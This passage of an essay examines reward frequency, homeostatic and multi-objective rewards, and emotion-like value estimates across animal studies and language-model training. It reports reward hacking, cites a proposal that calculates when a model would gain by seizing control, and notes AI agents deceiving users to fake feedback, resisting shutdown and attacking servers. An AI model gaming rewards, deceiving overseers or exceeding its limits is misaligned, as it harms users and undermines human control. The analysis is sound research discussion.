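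Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a method that needs no expert grader. They cut each attempt at a math problem in five places and had the model continue four times from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success at that point, and the reward for each segment is the change in that estimate from its start to its end. If three of the four continuations from one cut succeed but only one of the four from the next cut does, the segment in between gets −0.5, even if the original attempt reached the right answer. This is in essence the safe form of extra reward, with the chance of success as the potential and no discount.

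The continuations are expensive, taking up 91 percent of all the tokens the model generates. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got through 50 updates with these step rewards and 584 updates with ordinary GRPO. The result depends on what the researchers hold equal:

| Held equal | Accuracy with step rewards, compared with outcome reward alone |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
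| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

Versions that needed less compute came closer. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.8 points. A learned critic, which predicts the chance of success without any continuations, ended 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens in one version, but 0.7 points behind at equal training time because fitting it took time. So in these experiments, more frequent feedback made each update slightly better but slowed learning as a whole. However, the models were small and their answers were only a few hundred tokens long, which makes spreading one score over a whole answer a much milder problem than it would be over a million tokens.

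Singh and colleagues also tested the information argument more directly. A pass-or-fail score carries the most information when the model succeeds half the time, so they trained only on problems where a critic predicted a success rate near one half. For the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy on two of six models, by 1.7 and 0.8 points. But the gains mostly appeared where the problems were otherwise too hard for the model, not where the supply of informative prompts grew most. In a follow-up with twice the budget, the first model's gain shrank from 1.9 points at the original budget to 0.5 at the doubled one, as we would expect if the method affects only the speed of learning.

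For longer tasks, the best evidence comes from T1. Yang and colleagues first tried a pass-or-fail reward, which raised the original model's benchmark score from 43.8 to 47.2 percent, still below the 49.4 percent achieved by imitation alone. Many of the tasks were so hard that nearly every attempt scored zero. The researchers then gave each attempt one-twentieth of a point for every check it passed, and the imitation-trained model rose from 49.4 to 64.0 percent.

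The reward still arrives once, at the end of the attempt, so it is an outcome reward with more possible values, although the team calls it a dense process reward. A critic spreads the credit back over the attempt, much as the value estimate does in the ice cream example. When the team used the same reward with GRPO, which has no critic, the model was at 51.7 percent after both ten and twenty updates, whereas the version with a critic had passed 55 percent by then. It's harder to say how much the finer scores contributed, because the pass-or-fail run used different tasks and a different starting model, and the team reports no run in which only the reward differed.

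In other experiments, less frequent feedback worked surprisingly well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, studied a method that scores every token a student model writes by how much more or less probable it is under a teacher model than under the student. They discarded all but one or two of these scores per attempt. In seven of nine pairings of student and teacher, some version of this did better than using all the scores, and in the other two it did equally well. In one pairing, the student solved 8.7 percent of problems from three math contests before training, 27.5 percent after training with all the scores, 28.9 percent with two, and 15.6 percent with the score of one token chosen at random.

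This saves less work than it seems to, because the teacher still had to score every token before the researchers could select the most extreme ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that scores late in an attempt often correct mistakes that the student makes only because of an earlier mistake and may never make again. They also conjecture that using fewer scores passes on fewer of the teacher's own mistakes.

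### Spacing out rewards for mice

Animal researchers can change how often a reward comes without changing the reward. In the cleanest such test, by Burke and colleagues, mice needed about a tenth as many pairings to learn the link between a tone and sugar water when the pairings came ten times less often. The same ratio appeared with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, where the mice needed 176 and 17 pairings respectively. Across this range, the amount the mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the last one, so fitting more rewards into an hour did not increase how much they learned. A similar rule held for electric shocks.

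Neither the number of rewards per day nor the time spent in the apparatus explained the difference. Mice that received only six rewards a day, spaced a minute apart, learned as slowly per reward as those that received fifty. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterward made no significant difference. In another test, mice on the ten-minute schedule also got unannounced drops of chocolate milk between the sugar water rewards. If the time between rewards of either kind had set the learning rate, the mice should have needed about 27 pairings to learn about the sugar water, but they needed 12. They seem to have tracked the two rewards largely separately.

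*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* suggests why the brain might work this way, based on the theory that animals learn by looking back from a reward to its causes. An animal that forgets too quickly will miss causes that came long before the reward, and one that remembers for too long will link the reward to events that didn't cause it. How long it should remember therefore depends on how often events happen.

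By the standard used here, the spacing of rewards was mostly a superficial difference for these mice. They learned in the same total time and eventually licked at about the same rate in response to the tone. But licking varied more from mouse to mouse on the one-minute schedule, where two of nineteen never learned, and the dopamine response to the tone ended up larger when rewards were rarer. The rule also failed at gaps of an hour, where the mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

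GRPO also corrects for rare rewards, but only up to a point. A lone success in a group of eight gets a weight of +2.65, whether or not it is the model's first success in a thousand attempts. An agent's score may also come thousands of tokens after a decision, whereas these mice always got the sugar just over a second after the tone, however long the wait between pairings. The experiment is therefore evidence about infrequent rewards, but not about rewards that come long after the act.

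### How frequency could affect values

Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same weight, it can also strengthen habits that don't help with the task. Suppose the model wrote the user's password into a log file in both successes (+1.73 each) and one of the failures (−0.58) in the earlier group of eight attempts. The tests don't check for this, yet the net push toward doing it again is 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9. On other prompts, the habit will by chance appear mostly in failures, so the pushes should roughly cancel over a long training run.

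If all eight attempts include the habit, the weights sum to zero and training neither strengthens nor weakens it. Luck could therefore have lasting effects, because a few early coincidences could make a habit common until every attempt includes it and there are none without it for comparison. Geneticists call a similar process drift, in which a mutation that neither helps nor harms spreads by chance through a small population until every member has it. None of the experiments above tested whether this happens to the habits of language models. If it does, rare and noisy rewards would leave more of the model's character to chance, in addition to affecting how fast it learns.

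Shortcuts that do help earn the reward are a more predictable problem. A model that guesses at the cause of a bug instead of investigating may still pass most tests, and it will finish within its token limit more often. A school grade at the end of term has the same weakness, since it rewards copied homework as much as honest work. A parent sitting at the table can object to the copying as it happens, and the child may feel guilty even sooner. But the parent's disapproval penalizes copying, which the grade doesn't, so it changes the child's reward function as well as the timing of the feedback.

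Step-by-step scores from a grader likewise reflect the grader's opinions, including mistaken ones. Suppose a grader gives 0.1 for each sentence in which a model appears to check its work, and the right answer earns 1. Thirty empty sentences of checking would then earn as much as three right answers. In a long attempt, the model can be rewarded repeatedly for the same grading mistake, whereas an outcome score is given only once.

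Milder versions of this have appeared in experiments. Yang and colleagues found that smaller models rewarded for the number of checks they passed tended to drag out their attempts in order to pass more. Clay and colleagues first trained one model to avoid the right answer to their competition problem, then gave it partial credit for intermediate results. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. In their film quotation task, a model that already knew the quotation reproduced it word for word less often when they rewarded closeness than when they rewarded only an exact match.

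Partial credit can change which plan is best, even when the scoring has no mistakes. Suppose a task has twenty checks and there are two plans. The first reliably passes nineteen. The second passes all twenty half the time and ten otherwise, for an average of fifteen. The first plan scores higher if every passed check earns credit, but the second scores higher under pass-or-fail scoring because the first never passes all twenty. Either plan could be the right choice, depending on the work. Someone who adds partial credit only to speed up learning may therefore also train the model to favor steady progress over a chance of finishing.

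Step scores that come from the outcome itself, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments, don't add anyone's opinions to the reward, but they can still do damage if developers weight them too heavily. When Singh and colleagues gave them five times the usual weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent during training, although the scores still pointed in nearly the right direction. The same project found that changing what the reward accepts can alter a model's habits. The default grader gave credit for a correct final number even if it wasn't in the box the instructions called for, and some models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter grader removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

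Liu and colleagues come closest to showing that reward frequency can affect what a model learns apart from skill. They measured how far each student's choice of words was from its teacher's, with zero meaning identical. One student started at 0.441. Training with a score for every token brought it to 0.005, almost a copy. Training with only the most positive score from each attempt left it at 0.428, yet it solved about as many problems (16.4 percent, against 16.1). A student that copies its teacher that closely probably picks up more than mathematics, so dense scoring would be more likely to pass on any bad habits the teacher had. But the effect also depended on which scores the researchers kept. Keeping both the most positive and the most negative score from each attempt brought the student to 0.015, so two tokens per attempt could be enough to make a close copy.

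Human rewards for food, play and company are also frequent, but people keep them whether or not they ever lead to children. If these were safe extra rewards in the sense of the theorem, with reproduction as the real goal, a long and well-fed life without children would have to end with a punishment that canceled the pleasure of every meal. No such punishment occurs, and many people who decide against having children still care about food and friendship.

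## Does it matter that human rewards come in many kinds and can be satisfied?

People get rewards from food, warmth, play and company, and the first slice of pizza is usually more rewarding than the sixth. A coding model may get a single number per attempt, with the same reward for passing its thousandth task as for passing its first. These reward functions differ in how many things they respond to and whether any of those things ever stops being rewarding. Either difference can occur without the other. A machine that only regulates its own temperature has a single need that it can satisfy, while a trader may have a dozen sources of profit and never get enough from any of them.

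### How a reward runs out

Reward for bringing a bodily quantity closer to its healthy level is called homeostatic reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give it a formal definition. They describe the body's state as a set of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a healthy level. The drive measures the total distance from those levels, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

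reward = drive before − drive after

In a simplified version, the drive is the sum of the squared gaps. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, so its drive is 4² + 1² = 17. A unit of food narrows the first gap to 3 and lowers the drive to 10, a reward of 7. A unit of water would give a reward of only 1. The table compares an animal that keeps eating with a learner that gets a reward of 1 for every unit.

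| Unit of food | Gap before | Gap after | Homeostatic reward | Unbounded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 short | 3 short | 7 | 1 |
| Second | 3 short | 2 short | 5 | 1 |
| Third | 2 short | 1 short | 3 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 short | none | 1 | 1 |
| Fifth | none | 1 over | −1 | 1 |
| Sixth | 1 over | 2 over | −3 | 1 |

The unbounded learner never has a reason to stop, or to switch from food to water, whereas the homeostatic learner eats until water is worth as much as food, then satisfies both needs and stops.

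Keramati and Gutkin's full formula raises each gap to a power, adds the results and takes a root of the sum. With fourth powers and a square root, the first unit of food still earns a reward of about 7. The unit of water earns only 0.03 while the animal is that hungry, compared with 1 once it has eaten. Real needs compete in a similar way. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behavior, and a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

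Food is more rewarding when the animal is hungrier, but the animal can't gain by starving itself first, unlike the simulated cyclist that rode in circles to collect its reward again. Going from no gap to a gap of 4 gives a reward of −16, and closing the gap only gives the 16 back. The loss also comes first, so if the animal recovers one step later, a discount of 0.9 shrinks the gain to 14.4 and leaves a net loss of 1.6.

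Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any learner that discounts the future, the behavior that earns the most reward is also the behavior that keeps the body closest to its healthy levels over time. We can see why from the theorem of Ng and colleagues. If we take minus the drive as the potential, homeostatic reward is the safe kind of extra reward, which can't change which behavior is best, plus a penalty of (1 − γ) times the remaining drive at every step. The best behavior therefore depends only on the penalty. With γ at 0.9, the penalty at each step is a tenth of the remaining drive. Without discounting, the penalty disappears and the total reward depends only on where the animal starts and ends, so a nearly fatal detour wouldn't reduce it.

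The body has to deliver a reward before digestion, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much an outcome will help. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but did not learn to peck one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube. However, the total amount of water determined when the animals stopped, whether it came by mouth or by tube.

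Saccharin is sweet but has no calories. In the model, its taste leads the brain to overestimate how much it will help meet the animal's need for calories. Drinking it leaves that need unmet, so the next sip is as rewarding as the last. A reward that can be satisfied therefore limits what an animal pursues only if whatever triggers the reward also meets the need.

### When a need changes what an animal wants

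In the ice cream example, the child's estimate for the truck's tune changed only after the child experienced something better or worse than expected. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a bodily need can change what an animal wants without any such experience. They repeatedly showed rats a metal lever, along with a sound, and then squirted a very salty solution into the rats' mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The rats also saw a second lever before receiving sugar water, and they approached and nibbled that one.

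After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that created a strong need for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any previous day, although they had always found the salt solution disgusting. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore a third lever that predicted nothing. Once their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost some of its appeal.

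A stored estimate can't explain this, because it would have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt and liked it. Instead, the rats seem to have remembered that the lever meant salt and, when they saw it, worked out how much they wanted salt. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their learner that would do this by predicting what an action will bring, then rating that outcome by the body's current needs.

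Dopamine's role in this is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area respond differently to salt depending on the animal's sodium balance. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* explains responses of this kind with Keramati and Gutkin's theory. But in the first study, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens didn't change the animals' appetite for salt. Dopamine there may reflect the need for salt without making the animal seek it.

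When all eight attempts at a prompt pass, the GRPO update is zero, just as it is when all eight fail. The zero update means only that the model has nothing more to learn from that prompt. Although this can look like satiation, a satisfied need removes the wanting, and a model that passes every time goes on passing. The zero update is more like the lack of prediction error in a child who fully expects an ice cream and still wants it.

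The salt experiment also shows why it can help to keep different kinds of reward apart. A rat that had stored only a single number for each lever couldn't have revised one of those numbers when its need for salt changed, because it wouldn't have known which kind of outcome each lever predicted.

### Many rewards, or many forecasts of one?

Recent research has found that dopamine neurons differ in the prediction errors they signal, which may seem to show that the brain has many reward signals. In the simplest form of the prediction-error theory, every dopamine neuron signals the same error. Will Dabney and colleagues tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), using recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microliters. If all the neurons shared one forecast, they would all switch from a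 dip in firing to a burst at the same amount. Instead, a middling amount produced a dip in some neurons, signaling less reward than forecast, and a burst in others, signaling more.

Dabney and colleagues explain this by proposing that neurons differ in how strongly they learn from good and bad surprises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chances. A neuron that learns four times as much from good surprises settles on a forecast of 8, because 4 × (10 − 8) balances 8 − 0. A neuron with the opposite bias settles on 2. If the cue always led to a reward of 5, both would forecast 5. The spread of forecasts therefore gives the brain a measure of the cue's risk, which a single average could not.

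Other neurons differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025), Paul Masset and colleagues gave mice odors that signaled a reward after delays of 0.6 to about 9 seconds. As the delay grew, responses fell more steeply in some neurons than in others. This lets the brain tell a small reward soon from a large one later. For example, a reward of 10 three seconds away is worth 1.25 with a discount factor of 0.5 per second and 5.12 with a factor of 0.8. The ratio between these values is the same for any reward three seconds away, so it indicates the delay regardless of the reward's size. Margarida Sousa and colleagues, in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), combined the two ideas and showed that a population of neurons carries information about both how much reward to expect and when.

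These three studies show that the brain forecasts reward in more detail than a single number allows. They don't show that it has more kinds of reward, since the neurons were all forecasting the same drink. A more detailed forecast can change what an animal does without giving it anything new to want. For example, an animal that would die if it missed one more meal needs to know whether a food source is risky, not just how much food it provides on average.

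In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region toward the back of the brain, tracked how unexpected a movement was, not how valuable its outcome was. A signal like this would strengthen whatever the animal usually does after a given sound, which fits Anne Collins's account of habits. If dopamine works this way, some of what animals learn through it is not about reward.

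Burke and colleagues found more direct evidence of separate kinds of reward in an experiment where mice tracked sugar water and chocolate milk largely separately.

### Adding scores into one number

Developers often score an answer in several ways and add up the scores. Suppose a model makes three attempts at a request, and a grader scores each attempt out of 10 for helpfulness and out of 10 for safety.

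| Attempt | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful but reckless | 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.00 |
| Reasonable on both | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| Safe but useless | 1 | 9 | 10 | 4.00 |

If the reward is the plain sum, all three attempts score the group mean, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, even though two of them failed in opposite ways. If the developer adds the square roots instead, extra points count for less on a scale where the answer already does well. The balanced attempt then gets a weight of +1.41 and the others get −0.71 each. The model still receives one number per attempt, and both failures get the same number, but training now favors avoiding both.

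Changing the sum to a sum of square roots would affect what the model learns to do, but the number of scores wouldn't by itself. If a developer always adds ten scores with fixed weights, the reward function is the same as a single score equal to their weighted total. Homeostatic reward is also a single number covering every need in the body, but it differs in how it combines those needs.

Sutton has long defended the reward hypothesis, the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of one number received over time. David Abel and colleagues showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed this way if the reward can depend only on the current situation and action.

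Suppose a guard passes two junctions every night and should turn the same way at both, but it doesn't matter which way. If left and right earn *a* and *b* at the first junction, and *c* and *d* at the second, the two acceptable routes earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable routes can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. The problem goes away if the guard's situation includes a memory of the first turn, because the reward at the second junction can then depend on it.

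In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out when the hypothesis holds. The goal has to correspond to preferences that follow five rules, four standard in rational choice theory and one about how the future compares with the present. Under one of the standard rules, if someone prefers a good meal to no meal, and no meal to betraying a friend, there must be some gamble between the meal and the betrayal that they find exactly as good as no meal. A person who wouldn't accept any chance of the betrayal, however small, for a meal breaks this rule. No finite reward can represent that person's preferences exactly, though a very large penalty for betrayal comes close.

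In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue for keeping several objectives, including safety, separate. I think the theorems on either side settle less than they may seem to about which values form, because, like the theorem on extra rewards, they concern optimal behavior and not the motives behind it. But they do rule out the simple argument that a single number must turn a learner into a maximizer of one thing, since someone can design a single number to reward balance or having enough.

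### Can language models aim for enough?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can pursue goals of this kind. Two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each did ten runs of 100 steps in which they had to regulate imaginary bodily quantities. At each step the model chose how much to consume, and random changes then raised or lowered the quantity. The model earned 1 point for each unit consumed, but when the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of distance.

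Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to regulate, but with two they often did well at first and then pushed one far past its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini increased the amount it consumed by 5 units almost every time it added to the second quantity. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at once, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. The model earned 325 points for consumption at that step and lost about 110,000.

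In another task, the models divided up to 10 units per step between two goals, and each added unit earned fewer points as that goal's total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out balanced and then put everything into the first goal, which reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. By my calculation, its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned 6.3 in the second goal. By then it was also losing about 460 points a step to a penalty for imbalance. A hint that balance was beneficial helped, but didn't prevent every failure.

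Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on added-up scores may teach models to maximize one goal and neglect the rest. They note that one of Anthropic's early assistants was trained on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. They also suggest that the models were copying patterns in their own earlier answers. The second explanation seems more likely to me for the worst run, because a model trying to maximize its points would not have accepted those losses, and the steady increases of 5 look like the continuation of a number sequence. The models' weights didn't change during the test, so it measured whether they could follow instructions about levels. We can't infer from it what values a model would learn from training on rewards that run out, and we can infer little about the much stronger models of 2026.

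Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that if a model already has unintended preferences that take little to satisfy, developers should satisfy them as long as they don't catch the model undermining their control. The main analogy is hunger. Good people get hungry too, but most people would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to give people honest ways to get food.

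The obvious candidate is a model that wants high scores. Developers could promise it a full score for each task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it subverting them. To find the right reward, they would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 percent chance of whatever easily provided thing it wanted most. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the model found the two options about equally attractive.

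A model whose preferences can be satisfied has less to gain from seizing control than one that always wants more. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperating earns a model 1 for certain, seizing control would earn it 1,000, and a failed attempt would earn it nothing. A model that always wants more gains from any attempt with better than a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. A model that gets 99 percent of what it could ever want by cooperating gains only if the chance is above 99 percent. If it is only 90 percent sure that the developers will keep their promise to reward cooperation, that threshold falls to about 89 percent.

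But a preference that is easy to satisfy today may be hard to secure for the future. People, for example, store far more food than they could eat at one meal. Suppose a model will settle for nothing less than a modest reward every year for ten years, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that the developers stop providing it. Cooperating then gets the model what it wants only 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰), so seizing control would look better if it were more likely to succeed. Redwood Research classes preferences about distant or future events as hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over such events. The procedure for finding the right offer also assumes that developers can satisfy the model's preferences separately for each task. If a model wanted something that spans tasks, such as permanent storage of its weights, developers couldn't honestly test different offers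 and would have to rely on other evidence, such as what the model reports about itself.

The proposal has other risks. A satisfied model might give up after its code fails a few tests, just as a fed dog may not work for its trainer's food. Training could restore the effort, but might do so by making the model harder to satisfy. Satisfying a model's modest goals also leaves any ambitious goal it has with more influence over what it does. But if the model mostly wants to help, its wish to help gains that influence, which could improve work that nobody can easily check.

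A model's preferences may also be hard to find out. When the author tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. That could be true, or the model could have learned that admitting to them is unwelcome.

### Should AI have something like hunger?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that AI learn from many more signals than it does now. These would be grounded rewards, which come from the measured effects of an action rather than from a person's opinion of it beforehand. An assistant that helps someone get fit might learn from their heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and one that teaches Spanish might learn from exam results. A neural network would combine the signals into one reward, and the user's feedback would adjust how it combines them.

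This would give AI more kinds of reward, but not necessarily any that can be satisfied. For example, a reward for every step the user takes favors walking until the user is injured, while a reward that stops at a sensible number of steps doesn't. Silver and Sutton expect the network to correct such mistakes by changing the reward when users complain.

Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this works only as long as the AI can't control the feedback. A capable agent would learn that it can also get good readings and reports of contentment by deceiving or pressuring the user. More signals make simple cheating harder, because the agent has to fake all of them at once. But none of them rewards the agent for caring about the user, so Byrnes's objection would apply however many signals there were.

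In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that a small set of wants, such as hunger, durably controls a much larger cognitive system in biological brains, and that AI safety should learn from this. He says that a system knows an action is harmful if that fact is represented somewhere inside it, and cares if the fact changes what it does. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 knew in this sense but didn't care, since one wrote that they shouldn't do it and then carried on.

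Durability and satiation are separate properties, and hunger has both. Hunger returns every day because innate circuits keep sending signals throughout a person's life, whatever that person has learned. Language models usually have no reward function running after release, so they have nothing comparable to correct them if their behavior drifts. I think this difference is the most useful part of the comparison. But a durable want isn't necessarily a good one. A starving person may know that theft is wrong and still steal because of hunger.

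Zador also sees a better candidate for copying in the instincts that lead social animals to cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he suggests that these instincts could inspire methods for aligning AI. Byrnes has a similar preference and has concentrated on how the brain produces compassion. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* series separates the drives an AI would need to become capable, such as curiosity, from those that humans merely happen to have, such as hunger, which designers could leave out.

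There is also a practical reason not to give an AI needs of its own. An AI that needed to keep its batteries charged, for instance, would have a reason to resist anyone who wanted to switch it off. But the level that an AI keeps steady doesn't have to be its own. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that the readings in their tasks could come from another body, such as a human's. An AI rewarded for keeping a patient's blood sugar in the healthy range would gain nothing by giving more and more insulin. It could still get the same reward by tampering with the glucose meter, just as saccharin triggers a reward without feeding anyone.

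## What do emotions do that a task score does not?

Suppose someone tells a joke at dinner and nobody laughs. Their embarrassment acts as a negative reward for telling the joke. If they think of the same joke at the next dinner and feel dread, the dread acts as a value estimate, a prediction that telling the joke will go badly. If they had good news that morning, a cheerful mood may also make every smile at the table count for more than usual, so they learn more from the same reward. A task score can only do what the embarrassment does, which is to arrive after an attempt and make similar attempts more or less likely.

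### Feelings as rewards

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so a learner rewarded only with money would accept any offer above zero. A team at Brown University asked players to predict, before each offer, how much money they would get and how pleasant they would feel. Once the offer appeared, the players reported how they felt and then made their choice.

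In a made-up example, a player expects 35 cents but gets 20, an error of −15 cents. The player also expects to feel +50 on a pleasantness scale but feels −80, an error of −130. Among 364 real players, both kinds of error predicted rejections. On a common scale, pleasantness errors predicted them about 1.7 times as strongly as money errors.

In a second game, players sometimes earned the same amount whether they accepted an unfair split or punished the proposer. Players who felt worse than they had expected were still more likely to punish, and they quickly felt better after doing so. But in this game, errors in predicted feeling were no better than errors in predicted money at predicting their choices. Some players may also have decided to punish before they rated their feelings, so these experiments don't prove that the feelings caused the choices.

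"Reward" in these studies means money. The results suggest that the human reward function responds to more than the payoff, which would change what people come to care about. They don't show that people learn from emotion instead of reward, because the brain's own reward signal may well include the displeasure of an unfair offer. Heffner, Frömer and colleagues also report, in *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, that the two kinds of error produce distinguishable electrical activity in the brain.

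In the experiment behind *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, however, the size of the rewards affected players' choices but not their happiness, which followed the surprises that helped them learn how the game worked. Simulations in *The pursuit of happiness* suggest why this could be useful. Learners whose rewards depended partly on expectations and comparisons learned faster in many environments, but the values they learned could be far from the outcomes' objective worth.

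### Judging a plan before its outcome

The best-known evidence that feelings act as forecasts comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Players draw 100 cards from four decks, with payoffs that *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out in detail:

| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result |
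|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, kept preferring A and B. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the patients responded to wins and losses but never developed the warning response that healthy players had before drawing from a bad deck. Damasio calls such bodily warnings somatic markers. In terms of the ice cream example, the patients still got the reward or punishment at the last step, but their forecast at the earlier step never changed.

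Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this explanation in 2004. They questioned healthy players more closely and found that the players knew which decks were better earlier than the Iowa team had thought, so the players may have been choosing by conscious knowledge. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the critics had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. Other researchers then measured both knowledge and skin responses in healthy players. They found no reliable warning response before the players knew enough to choose well, which took most of them about 40 cards. This is evidence against the claim that the feeling comes before the knowledge. But Maia and McClelland's players could describe the best strategy more reliably than they followed it, so feelings may still help people act on what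 they know.

The patients may instead have formed a forecast but failed to revise it or act on the revision. Deck B pays $100 eight times before its first loss, so it looks good at first, and *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* points out that people with this kind of brain damage are poor at changing a choice that used to be rewarded. Under either explanation, the patients still reacted to rewards and punishments but had difficulty using them to guide later choices.

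### Mood changes how much a reward teaches

In *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, Eldar and Niv (2015) had 56 people learn which slot machines in a set were most likely to pay 25 cents. Each person then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune and learned about a second set of machines. Finally, they chose between machines from the first and second sets that paid out about equally often.

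Among people whose moods tended to be unstable, the winners preferred the machines they had played after the wheel, and the losers preferred the earlier ones. The wheel didn't change their estimates of how often each machine paid, so it seems to have changed how good each payment felt. Brain scans showed a matching change in the striatum's response to rewards. People with stable moods showed no such preference. The groups were small, and the effect on choices was only just statistically significant in both experiments.

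In a simulation of the unstable case, the reward was always 10, but it felt like 12 in the best possible mood and about 8.3 in the worst. A good mood therefore raised the learner's estimate of the reward above 10. Once the mood faded, the reward fell short of that estimate, which caused a bad mood and pushed the estimate below 10. The mood and the estimate kept swinging up and down.

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that a milder bias is useful. After heavy rain, every fruit tree in an area may bear more fruit than usual. An animal that learned about each tree separately would have to rediscover this at every tree. If a few good surprises improve its mood, and the mood makes the next fruit seem better, its estimates for the other trees rise faster. Ideally, the mood lasts only until those estimates catch up. Such a mood would mostly affect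 how fast the animal learns, but one that is too strong or lasts too long leaves people preferring things that are no better.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, winning or losing on a wheel changed people's mood but not how well they learned immediately afterward, although differences in their preferences appeared one and two days later. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* reports that an effect of good mood on learning emerged when people took SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant.

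A mood that simply made every reward larger would have no effect in GRPO, where the size of the reward doesn't matter.

### Does AI training need a value estimate?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks emotions help people make decisions in a way that current AI training largely lacks. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. When Patel asked what corresponds to emotion in machine learning, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing", and added that value functions don't currently play a prominent role.

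Sutskever's example is a model that spends a thousand steps on one approach to a problem before finding that it won't work. With a value estimate, the model could learn at that point to avoid the approach in similar cases, without waiting for a grade on its final answer. GRPO doesn't use a critic, the component that makes such estimates. Patel raised a common objection, that a critic may be hard to train because a model often tries a wrong approach, backtracks and still succeeds. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning.

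Some researchers have kept or restored the critic, including the T1 team, whose model improved faster with one than with GRPO. A critic is usually a separate large model, which uses memory and computing time. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, avoids this by using the reward model as the critic too. An ordinary reward model is trained to score only finished answers, and its scores for unfinished ones are close to noise. Nikulkov added two penalties to its training, one for partial scores that differ from the final score and one for sudden jumps in score between neighboring tokens.

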